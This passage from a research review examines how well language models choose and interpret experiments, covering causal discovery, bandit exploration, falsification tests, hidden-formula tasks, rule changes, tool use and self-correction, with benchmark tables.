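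| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 (August 2025) did better than the average adult under both rules. The other five models did worse than the adults under the "all" rule. The 24 trials were six arrangements of the objects, each run four times at a sampling temperature of zero, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would. Samiei and colleagues' comparison showing that most models fell short of the "top" human participants is uninformative, because they defined that group as the people who answered everything correctly.

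Samiei and colleagues conclude that models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions", but they ran all six models only in the active condition. Without passive runs to compare against, there is no way to tell whether a model gains from choosing. A fair test would give each model the record of another model's trials and compare its answers with those of the model that chose the trials.

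No plan can guarantee to identify one of 26 possible machines in fewer than five tests, because four tests with two possible results each can distinguish at most 16 cases. The adults who succeeded under the "all" rule took more than twice as many. But their problem was harder than this calculation assumes, because Samiei and colleagues explicitly told them about the two possible rules only after they had finished testing.

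"All" rules require more tests largely because the obvious strategy, testing each object on its own, fails. Those four tests are enough to identify every "any" rule. But if the rule is "all of A and B", they produce four failures, and the 11 "all" rules with two or more objects remain possible. The experimenter then has to test objects in combination.

### Do interventions improve the models' answers?

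Deb and colleagues compared models with and without interventions. They created 48 hidden systems of four to seven variables and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to draw arrows showing which variables influence which. Each model first received between 15 and 50 rows of observations. In the active condition, it could then set a variable to a chosen value and collect new data, with a budget large enough for an ideal experimenter to determine every arrow. The F1 score combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model found.

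Deb and colleagues also tested a conventional statistical method, the PC algorithm. It looks for correlations that disappear when other variables are held constant, and leaves a connection's direction undecided if the data cannot determine it. With observations alone it scored 13.6%. The score rose to 42.7% when the researchers added a simple rule that set the variable with the most connections of undecided direction to a high value and checked which of its neighbours shifted. The first score was low partly because a connection without a direction earns nothing on this measure, but the increase shows that the interventions helped determine direction.

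The language models hardly benefited from interventions. GPT-5.4 scored 22.6% from observations and 22.9% with interventions, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 36.1% to 31.7%. The average number of wrong, missing or undecided arrows fell slightly for both, from 9.40 to 9.27 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.46 to 7.25 for Sonnet 4.6. These differences are small for a test with eight systems at each of six difficulty levels. The systems contained so many arrows that random guesses scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on the main measure.

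In these runs, the models received the raw data as text and had no statistical tools. When they were given tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, interventions raised GPT-5.4's score from 13.3% to 18.8% and Sonnet 4.6's from 15.0% to 28.0%, but neither model matched its own score with raw data alone. Experiments can give an agent information that observation can't, but the agent still has to choose useful experiments and interpret the results correctly.

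### Learning how to experiment from text

Language models learn passively in training, by predicting other people's text. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions and experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reply that passive data can include interventions as well as observations. Scientific papers and programmers' accounts of finding bugs describe interventions and their results, and these remain interventions for somebody who only reads about them.

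In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network only to imitate an expert program. The program worked on systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed from one episode to the next. It first set each variable in turn and recorded the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action based on what it had found. In the training examples, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test systems D was either the most important influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E.

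The network experimented on the new systems, found the connection and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler ones, such as repeating the action that had previously given the highest value. The method it had learned for finding causes also worked for a cause it had never seen.

The network did much worse when it could only watch the variables instead of experimenting on them, though still better than with no data at all. Training can thus teach a model how to investigate, but the model still needs evidence from any unfamiliar system it investigates.

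Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each game, color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model could change one feature of an object to make it unique, and then learned whether choosing that object earned the reward. Its prompt contained four example games, in which the relevant feature was always one of two, such as color or shape. It then played a game in which the third feature mattered, and succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

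This was easier than designing an experiment from scratch, because the model chose from short lists of options and the examples always tested the features in the same order. The researchers had also picked the best of ten sets of examples for each condition. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, performance dropped, most severely for texture, the last feature in that order.

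### When a model mistakes its own action for evidence

Imitating an expert can go wrong if the expert knew something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

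Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, and its choice becomes part of its context. In the training records, such a choice was a reliable sign of where the prize was, so the model predicts with certainty that it has found the prize, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is, when only the result of the action provides such evidence.

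The difference is easy to see in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The mistaken calculation and the correct one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The extra term, P(a | θ), is the probability that an expert who knew θ would take this action. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action, but not when the model chose it without knowing θ.

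Opening the box reveals the mistake at once, but the mistake can persist when results are ambiguous. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model gives the third machine a 20% chance of being the best, then tries it and wins nothing. The correct calculation lowers that chance to 8%, while the mistaken one raises it to 33% because it gives the model's choice more weight than the loss. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the mistaken method settled mostly on a bad machine twice, while the correct method ended up mainly on the best machine all three times.

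The model that Kwon and colleagues tested also tended to repeat its failed programs, but simple copying would have the same effect. Their experiment did not test for hidden knowledge in the training data.

Ortega and colleagues show that imitation avoids this problem when the record contains everything the expert used to decide, because the mistaken and correct calculations then agree. This helps explain why Lampinen and colleagues' networks succeeded. Their expert started each episode without knowing the connections and discovered them through experiments that appeared in the record. By that reasoning, a transcript of an engineer tracking down an unknown fault should teach experimenting better than one of an engineer who already knew the cause and went straight to the repair.

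Training can also correct the error directly. Ortega and colleagues let the model act, then have an expert who knows the hidden fact show it the right action. The model learns from that correction, while its own action stays in the record. They found no general way to do this with a fixed collection of demonstrations, because the collection does not show how the expert would have continued after the model's mistake. Lampinen and colleagues likewise expect models to develop more reliable experimental strategies if they are also trained on the consequences of their own actions.

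## How well do current models choose their experiments?

Current models often choose their experiments badly, though in different ways. In tests from October 2026, some models used most of their budget re-measuring a few candidates, while another relied on single readings. On a benchmark whose hidden rules change without warning, the best model scored 67%, where random choices would score zero.

An agent that runs experiments can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose it must find the fastest of five delivery firms. It may test too little, settling on the first firm that delivers overnight. It may choose uninformative tests, such as sending every parcel to a town that all five firms reach in a day. It may misread its results, for example by miscalculating a firm's average delivery time. Or it may rely on outdated results and keep using the firm that was fastest before a strike. All four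 mistakes can lead to the wrong firm, so the final choice alone doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

### Exploring and exploiting

The multi-armed bandit is a simple model of the choice between trying something uncertain and repeating what has worked. An agent faces several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability, and it sees only the result of the button it presses. Exploitation means pressing the button with the best record, and exploration means pressing another one to learn more about it.

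A "greedy" agent presses each button once and then always chooses the one with the highest average payout. Suppose the best of five buttons pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. If the best button pays nothing on its first press and at least one other button pays, the agent never goes back to it, because the best button's average stays at zero while the other button's average stays above zero. The probability of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%.

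Standard bandit algorithms avoid this trap by giving credit for uncertainty. One version of the upper confidence bound algorithm presses the button with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. After 100 presses, a button that paid on 40 of its 80 presses scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. A button that paid once in five presses scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the algorithm tries it again despite its worse record.

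### GPT-4 and the five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this five-button problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In each of 100 rounds, the model read a description of the problem and the history of its presses, then chose a button. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by adding a hint to explore or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

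Total winnings over 100 rounds depend too much on luck to separate good strategies from bad ones, so the researchers counted two kinds of failure. In a suffix failure, the model never presses the best button in the second half of the run. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often instead of using what it has learned. Seven of the ten GPT-4 setups in the main test had suffix failures in 20% to 70% of runs, compared with 48% for the greedy strategy and 2% for the upper confidence bound. Two others pressed the buttons too evenly.

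The only setup that avoided both failures combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each button's presses and average payout. In 40 longer runs of 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures 3% of the time, compared with 12% when it saw the raw history instead of the summary. In the 100-round test, however, its median winnings were lower than those of GPT-4 with the most basic prompt, because some runs with the basic prompt settled on the right button early by luck. When the basic setup ran for 500 rounds, more than 60% of its runs had suffix failures and its winnings fell well behind those of the standard algorithms.

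A suffix failure shows that the model tested the best option too little, but not why. The model may have committed too early or misjudged the averages. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the two skills separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*. They gave models a complete history and asked only for the button with the highest average. This requires no exploration, so a wrong answer means the model misjudged the averages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed poorly and tended to get worse as the history grew, while GPT-5-mini was always right. Some of the apparent exploration failures in 2024 were therefore probably caused by arithmetic errors.

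Newer models still misread more complicated results. In another of these tests, the best action depended on a situation described in words, such as which animals or objects were in a room. GPT-5.2 chose correctly less often than a simple linear regression, which was right only about 70% of the time because the true relationship was not linear.

Models were better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to pick ten films from a list of 1,682, then used a bandit algorithm to find out which of them a particular user liked. The algorithm scored about 735 points in 1,000 rounds, compared with 570 when it started from ten random films. But the model picked all ten films before seeing any results, so this shows useful background knowledge rather than skill at choosing the next experiment.

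Training may help with that skill. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on bandit problems explored better on similar ones. Reasoning before each choice seems to help mainly in simple cases. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of models with people, in which reasoning made the models more human-like on simple, stable bandits, but they still struggled to direct their exploration in more complex ones.

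### Testing again or trying something new

When measurements are noisy, an agent also has to decide whether to repeat one that looks promising. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studied this with five language models in a simulated search for better proteins. Each candidate is a string of four letters, which gives 160,000 possibilities, and only 7% of them work at all. The agent can make 60 measurements, each with a random error of about 7%. It then names one candidate, which the researchers score by its true value.

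Telling close candidates apart takes many repeated measurements. Suppose two candidates have true values of 7.9 and 7.7. After one reading each, the worse one looks better about 40% of the time. Sixteen readings each would reduce this to about 16%, but would use more than half of the budget for a gain of at most 0.2, when an untested candidate might be much better than both.

The table shows the share of each model's measurements that went to candidates it had already ordered, and the true value of its final choice. The best possible value is 8.76 in both cases. GB1 is a real protein dataset with scrambled letters, so a model can't answer from memory.

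| | Repeats, artificial data | Final choice | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries one-letter changes to it. It had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose the number of repeats that worked best on each dataset. On the artificial data, the models' final choices hardly differed despite very different testing habits. On GB1, the two models that repeated more than 90% of their measurements tried only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates on average, and they did far worse than the rest.

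Because the true values are known, Karim and Keon could divide each model's shortfall into two parts:

shortfall = (best possible − best measured) + (best measured − final choice)

On the artificial data, the three models that repeated tests most often lost about 1.0 in the first part, compared with 0.67 for the scripted rule, because they tested too few candidates. They were very good at picking the best of the candidates they had tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested enough candidates but lost 0.38 in the second part, compared with 0.23 for the rule, because it tested its favorites too few times and often chose one after a single lucky reading.

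A running summary of the averages, which had helped GPT-4 in the bandit study, changed the share of repeated tests by at most five percentage points in the three models that repeated most. A list of untried candidates reduced that share in all three. On GB1, the list also closed most of the gap between the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 and those of the scripted rule. These models evidently re-tested candidates because they had run out of new ideas, not because they had lost track of their results.

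Agents also commit too early in other tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reviewed 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and assigned each to one or more categories. The agent explored too little in 38, failed to use information it had already found in 27, and repeated invalid actions despite negative feedback in 13. These labels are also judgements about transcripts rather than experimental results. *Failing to Explore* (2026) also reports premature commitment, and finds that running several attempts in parallel or periodically summarizing progress improved results.

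### Tests that cannot refute a guess

A new test still provides no information if the agent's guess and the true rule predict the same result. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 by telling people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asking them to propose other triples to find it. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" might test 8-10-12 and hear that it fitted. But 8-10-12 also fits the true rule, which was "any three increasing numbers". Testing 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

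*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested models on a version of this task with 80 games of up to 45 rounds each. In each round, the model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. A test counted as compatible if the triple fitted the guess and incompatible if it did not. Every model tested favored compatible tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about two incompatible tests for every three compatible ones and found the rule in 73% of games. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, made one for every seven and found the rule in 41%.

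Models with a larger share of incompatible tests tended to succeed more often, but this may be because stronger models are better at everything. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. One prompt asked for a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and another asked the model to look for the hidden rule and its complement together. Average success in the six setups with reasoning rose from 42% to 56%. In the five setups without reasoning, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%. Both prompts may also have affected success in ways other than changing the models' tests.

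A higher ratio of incompatible to compatible tests does not always mean more success. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though this ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Also, a game counted as a success if any of up to 45 guesses was right, so a model that made many good guesses could do well with poor tests.

A compatible test can also be informative. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which extends Wason's task from numbers to hidden properties of meaning, takes this point from a 1987 paper by Klayman and Ha. If the guess is "increasing numbers" but the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets the answer "no", which refutes the guess. The ratio that Jhaveri and colleagues used can therefore identify uninformative tests only when the true rule is usually broader than the guess, as they assume it is in their games.

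### Finding a hidden formula

An experiment can also be uninformative because it changes too many things at once. Suppose the hidden formula is D = A + B/C, and the agent starts with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 3, so D is 4. Raising A to 3 raises D to 5, which suggests that A is simply added. If the agent instead raises A to 3 and B to 12 together, D becomes 7, and the agent cannot tell how much of the increase came from each change.

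*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei et al., 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 174 such formulas with three to five variables. Without examples or guidance, GPT-4o found 16.1% of the formulas, and none of the others found more than 12.6%. In a hand-labelled sample of runs, the agents changed exactly one variable in only 21.6% of their experiments.

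The agents were also poor at revising their hypotheses. Among the sampled runs in which Qwen2.5-32B proposed more than one formula, it repeated an earlier proposal in 44%, adjusted a number in 38%, and added or changed a term containing a variable in 31%. Llama-3.3-70B repeated itself less often and changed terms more often. Adjusting a number can't fix a formula with the wrong structure, such as A × B when the true formula is A + B/C. Knežević and colleagues suggest that the first guess influenced how the agents interpreted later evidence. But the sample is small, and a model that can't think of a better formula may produce the same pattern.

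In another condition, the researchers told the agents to change one variable at a time, describe the effect, and propose a formula after a set number of observations. A checker then told them whether the formula was correct. The share of one-variable experiments rose to 91.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.7%. GPT-4o's success rate rose only from 16.1% to 19.5%, the same rate it reached with the checker alone.

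Even when the researchers gave the agents one-variable observations collected in advance, GPT-4o found only 16.7% of the formulas, the best result of any model without examples. The study can therefore detect both uninformative tests and trouble interpreting good ones. The seven models tested are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

### When the rule changes

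All of these tasks have fixed rules, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) the rule changes partway through, and nobody tells the agent. In one of its 256 tasks, the agent supervises a factory. For each work order, it sees eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labor and the trend in the line's output, and chooses one of four actions, from keeping the current schedule to moving the order elsewhere.

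Only three of the eight numbers matter. A hidden rule combines them into a score between −1 and 1, and higher scores require stronger action, with boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The rule may add the numbers up, require several conditions to all be met, require at least one condition to be met, or check conditions in a fixed order. The agent knows these four kinds of rule but not which one applies.

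The model has to decide 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see what all four actions would earn in each. Its probes stay in the context, but for cases it has already decided, only what it earned remains. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a new number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the other two starts to have the opposite effect.

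The calibrated score gives partial credit for nearly correct decisions. In one factory case, the four actions earn 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. With the worst action set to 0 and the best to 1, these become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0, and a random choice would earn 0.40 on average. The calibrated score is

(p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the agent's average on the rescaled measure and b is the average for random choices. If every case looked like this one, always choosing the first action would give (0.57 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 28%. Perfect choices would give 100%.

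Wang and colleagues also changed the conditions in three ways for every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last three columns show the effect of each change in percentage points.

| | Calibrated score | Probes per task | Past cases kept visible | No rule change | Forced probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | +4.7 | +0.6 | −7.9 |
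| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | +17.5 | +14.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | −3.9 | +12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | +16.4 | +6.1 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | +15.9 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | +15.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | +5.7 | +0.6 | −4.1 |

Keeping past cases visible raised the score by an average of 9.4 points for the six models in the paper's main comparison, or 10.3 for all seven. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason well from evidence but gather it poorly. The gain does show that most agents lacked useful evidence, but not that their probes were bad, because the past cases were added to the agents' own probes and resembled the cases still to come. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra cases. It ran 17 probes instead of 42 and almost never repeated an old one after the change, so it may have relied on evidence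 that was no longer valid.

Keeping the rule fixed raised the average by 6.2 points for the same six models and by 5.3 points for all seven. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing, so most of Sol's mistakes must have another cause.

Agents report which numbers matter, and in which direction, both before the change and at the end, so the benchmark can identify outdated beliefs directly. The two answers were identical in 36% of tasks. Across all models, agents correctly identified 34% of the changes to the set of numbers that mattered, but only 11% of the reversals in direction. The six models that did clearly better than chance scored an average of 27 points lower in the first batch after the change, and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

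Forcing the agents to probe before every batch raised the average number of probes from 43 to 63 across the seven models but did not improve their decisions. The average score fell by 1.4 points, or by 2.0 for the six models in the main comparison, and the overall change was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes and lost 2.8 points, while GPT-6 Sol went from 99 probes to 120 and lost 7.9 points. Under normal conditions, when not forced to probe, models that probed more generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.92. Stronger models probably both probe more and make better use of the results, and making a weaker model probe more doesn't make it better at using them.

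Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, but they did not measure the quality of the probes. In one of their own examples, the probes were informative, but the agent did not apply what they showed. In the factory task, after the rule had changed, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in the trend in output. With the higher trend, the second-mildest action earned less and the next stronger one earned more, so a rising trend now called for stronger action, whereas under the old rule it had called for weaker action. In the next batch, Sol chose the strongest action for an order on a line whose output was falling steeply, as the old rule would suggest, and earned the lowest possible amount. At the end of the task, it correctly named the number that had become relevant, but it still described the effect of the trend as it had been under the old rule.

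## What do code execution and web search add?

Running code lets a model test claims about programs and calculations, and web search lets it read what other people have reported. Both can give the model information it could not get by rereading its own answer. How much they help depends on the task. On short programming problems, an interpreter, which runs code the model writes, barely changes the scores of strong recent models. In a 2025 test on altered laws of physics, the six strongest of eleven models did worse with an interpreter than without it.

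### One tool call in the search for a bug

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A member with a 10% discount orders goods worth exactly £50, and the shop adds a £5 delivery charge. The owner asks an agent to find the bug. The charge comes from a private library, a package of ready-made code that the agent can run but not read.

The library might require more than £50 instead of at least £50, or it might apply the limit to the discounted price, which is £45. Either mistake would produce the charge that the member paid, so the complaint doesn't show which one the library makes. The agent may guess the first because programmers often make that mistake. A £50 order from a customer without a discount would distinguish the two, because the library would add £5 if it requires more than £50 and nothing if it checks the discounted price.

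To run this test, the model generates a request containing the name of the code tool and one line of Python, `print(delivery_charge(goods=50, discount=0))`. The scaffold checks that the request has the right form and passes the line to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the code can reach. Python runs the line there and prints 0, which the scaffold adds to the context as the tool's result. If the code had printed a million lines, the scaffold would probably have cut most of them and left only the rest in the context.

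The result of 0 rules out the wrong limit if the library behaves the same way in the sandbox as in the shop. It doesn't prove that the library checks the discounted price, because the library might be charging every member by mistake. Testing a £60 order from a member would distinguish between these two explanations.

| Order | If the limit is "more than £50" | If the library checks the discounted price | If it charges every member |
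|---|---|---|---|
| Member, £50 (the complaint) | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| No discount, £50 | £5 | £0 | £0 |
| Member, £60 | £0 | £0 | £5 |

If the £60 order also returns 0, the discounted price is the only one of these explanations left, though there may be others the agent hasn't thought of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a failing test can expose a symptom without identifying its cause.

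Suppose the agent tries to repair the program by lowering the limit to £45. All three orders in the table now correctly get free delivery, so all three tests pass. But a customer without a discount who spends £46 now wrongly gets free delivery too. A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected output for that input in that environment, and the expected output may itself be wrong.

### What different tools can establish

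Running code gives evidence about the code that ran. If the agent had written and tested its own version of the delivery rule, it would have learned how that version behaves, not how the shop's library does. Similarly, an engineer's calculation can show that a bridge would hold under certain loads, but not that real traffic will stay within them.

A web search returns what somebody has written. A forum post might state that the shop's library checks discounted prices, but it might describe an older version, be mistaken, or have been planted to mislead agents. Ten pages with the same claim are little better evidence than one if nine of them copied it from the tenth. When the agent can test a claim, it can treat the post as a suggestion and run the test. It can't rerun a ten-year drug trial, so it has to rely on reports of the result.

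An agent with a shell (a tool for giving commands to a computer), a browser or a laboratory instrument can change the system it is studying and measure the effect, rather than only observe it. It can restart a server and time the responses, place a trial order on a shop's website, or heat a sample and record when it melts. But an agent that only reads pages in its browser is still relying on reports. Measuring the real system gives the most direct evidence, though the measurements may be noisy and a careless test could charge a real customer.

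### Can a model find its own mistakes without outside feedback?

Research on self-correction can show how much outside feedback matters, because it compares models that receive it with models that only review their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, software checked each answer against the answer key and ended the process once the answer was correct. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer without any outside feedback.

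GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA consists of questions that require several facts, and the models had to answer these from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | First answer | With the answer key | With its own criticism only, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
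| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key, like the verdicts that Tu and colleagues gave, lets a model keep a correct answer and guess again after a wrong one. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong first answer, two more guesses among the remaining four would be right half the time. Guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

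Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 more often changed a right answer on GSM8K to a wrong one than the reverse. Its collapse on CommonSenseQA was probably related to the request for criticism. Huang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's wrong options often look relevant, and that the request pushes the model towards a different option. The wording mattered for stronger models too. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain why, its score fell by only half a point on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, or one question in 200. For that model, the results are better evidence that self-criticism didn't help than that it did harm.

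Reviewing also takes extra calls to the model, which could be used for fresh attempts instead. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers to GSM8K problems. After nine responses, the group was right 83.0% of the time, while a majority vote over nine independent answers was right 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct their answers to general tasks when prompted to generate their own feedback. Models could correct their answers when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running their code in an interpreter, or when developers had trained them to do so, often on more than 100,000 examples. The survey attributes the failures mainly to poor feedback, because models could usually improve an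 answer once they had reliable information about what was wrong with it.

Kamoi and colleagues also explain why some earlier successes were misleading. A model may do better on its second attempt only because the first prompt was poor. *Self-Refine* (2023) reported such an improvement on a task where the model had to write text using a given list of words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. A similar problem arises if a model can search the web only while checking its answer. The final answer may well be better, but searching before the first answer might have helped as much, so the result doesn't show that checking was necessary.

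Some tasks are exceptions because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the number puzzle that Song and colleagues used, it only has to do the arithmetic to check an answer, which may be why GPT-4.1's scores for its own steps were useful.

The exceptions suggest that more computation can expose some errors but can't replace new evidence. The critic in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) receives only the question and the proposed answer. It can catch a slip in the reasoning by working through the same evidence again, but it can't discover that a library changed last week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a second model's criticism is not external evidence merely because it came from a separate call. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise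 concludes that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback can't identify the missing information.

Research since 2025 is more favorable to self-correction within a model's reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open models and gave them no feedback. The models often corrected the errors before finishing their response, even when their developers had not trained them to reason at length. However, a planted error may be easier to notice than one that comes from the model's own misunderstanding. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes supporting evidence from Li (2026), who found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, apparently because the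 errors that strong models still make are deeper.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, may correct themselves several times before the user sees a first answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that asking such a model to revise its answer measures the effect of a further review after that reasoning. If the extra review changes little, the model may still have corrected itself earlier.

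### Recent models with and without tools

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compared the same models with and without an interpreter on the 164 short Python tasks of HumanEval+, with five attempts at each task. The interpreter changed the models' success rates by between −0.98 and +1.71 percentage points. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 went from 92.80% to 94.15%, about 11 more successes in 820 attempts, although the researchers could not verify the Claude models' settings. The models rarely failed without the interpreter, so it had little room to improve their results. The tasks also state what the program should do and don't involve an unfamiliar system, so a strong model can often work out the result by reasoning.

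The difference was much larger in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which used 100 research-level mathematics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 with web search but no interpreter, and 90 with code execution. The run with code execution also used the model's highest reasoning effort instead of its second-highest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code execution. Without an interpreter, the model often used up its token budget on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. It was right on 81% of the 84 it answered. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving an answer more often, whether because of the code or the higher effort.

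The repeated searches also show that access to a tool doesn't guarantee useful evidence. The questions drew on their contributors' recent papers, some not yet public, so there might have been nothing for another search to find. OpenAI's account of early scientific work with GPT-5 describes literature search as an emerging capability but leaves scientists to validate the results. Such accounts can't show how much search contributed unless they compare the same model with and without it.

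### When an interpreter made models worse

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on physical laws that no textbook contains. It changes the operators or exponents in 12 real laws, such as those for gravitation and radioactive decay, to make 108 new ones. The agent chooses the inputs of an experiment, gets the results from a simulator, and eventually submits a formula.

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is F = G·m₁·m₂ / r², so doubling the distance r divides the force by four. Suppose the agent keeps the masses fixed, doubles the distance, and sees the force fall from 8 to 1. If the force depends on a power of the distance, the exponent is

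n = log(8/1) / log(2) = 3

A model answering from memory would have given 2. A measurement at a third distance would test whether the force follows a power of the distance.

In the harder versions, the altered law is part of a larger system. The agent might see only how a body moves and have to infer the force using other equations in the prompt. With three versions of each law, there are 324 tasks. Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which the submitted formula has the right structure, ignoring the values of physical constants.

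Agents could run experiments in both conditions, but they could run Python in only one. The comparison therefore measures the effect of extra calculation, not of outside evidence.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 |
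| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 |
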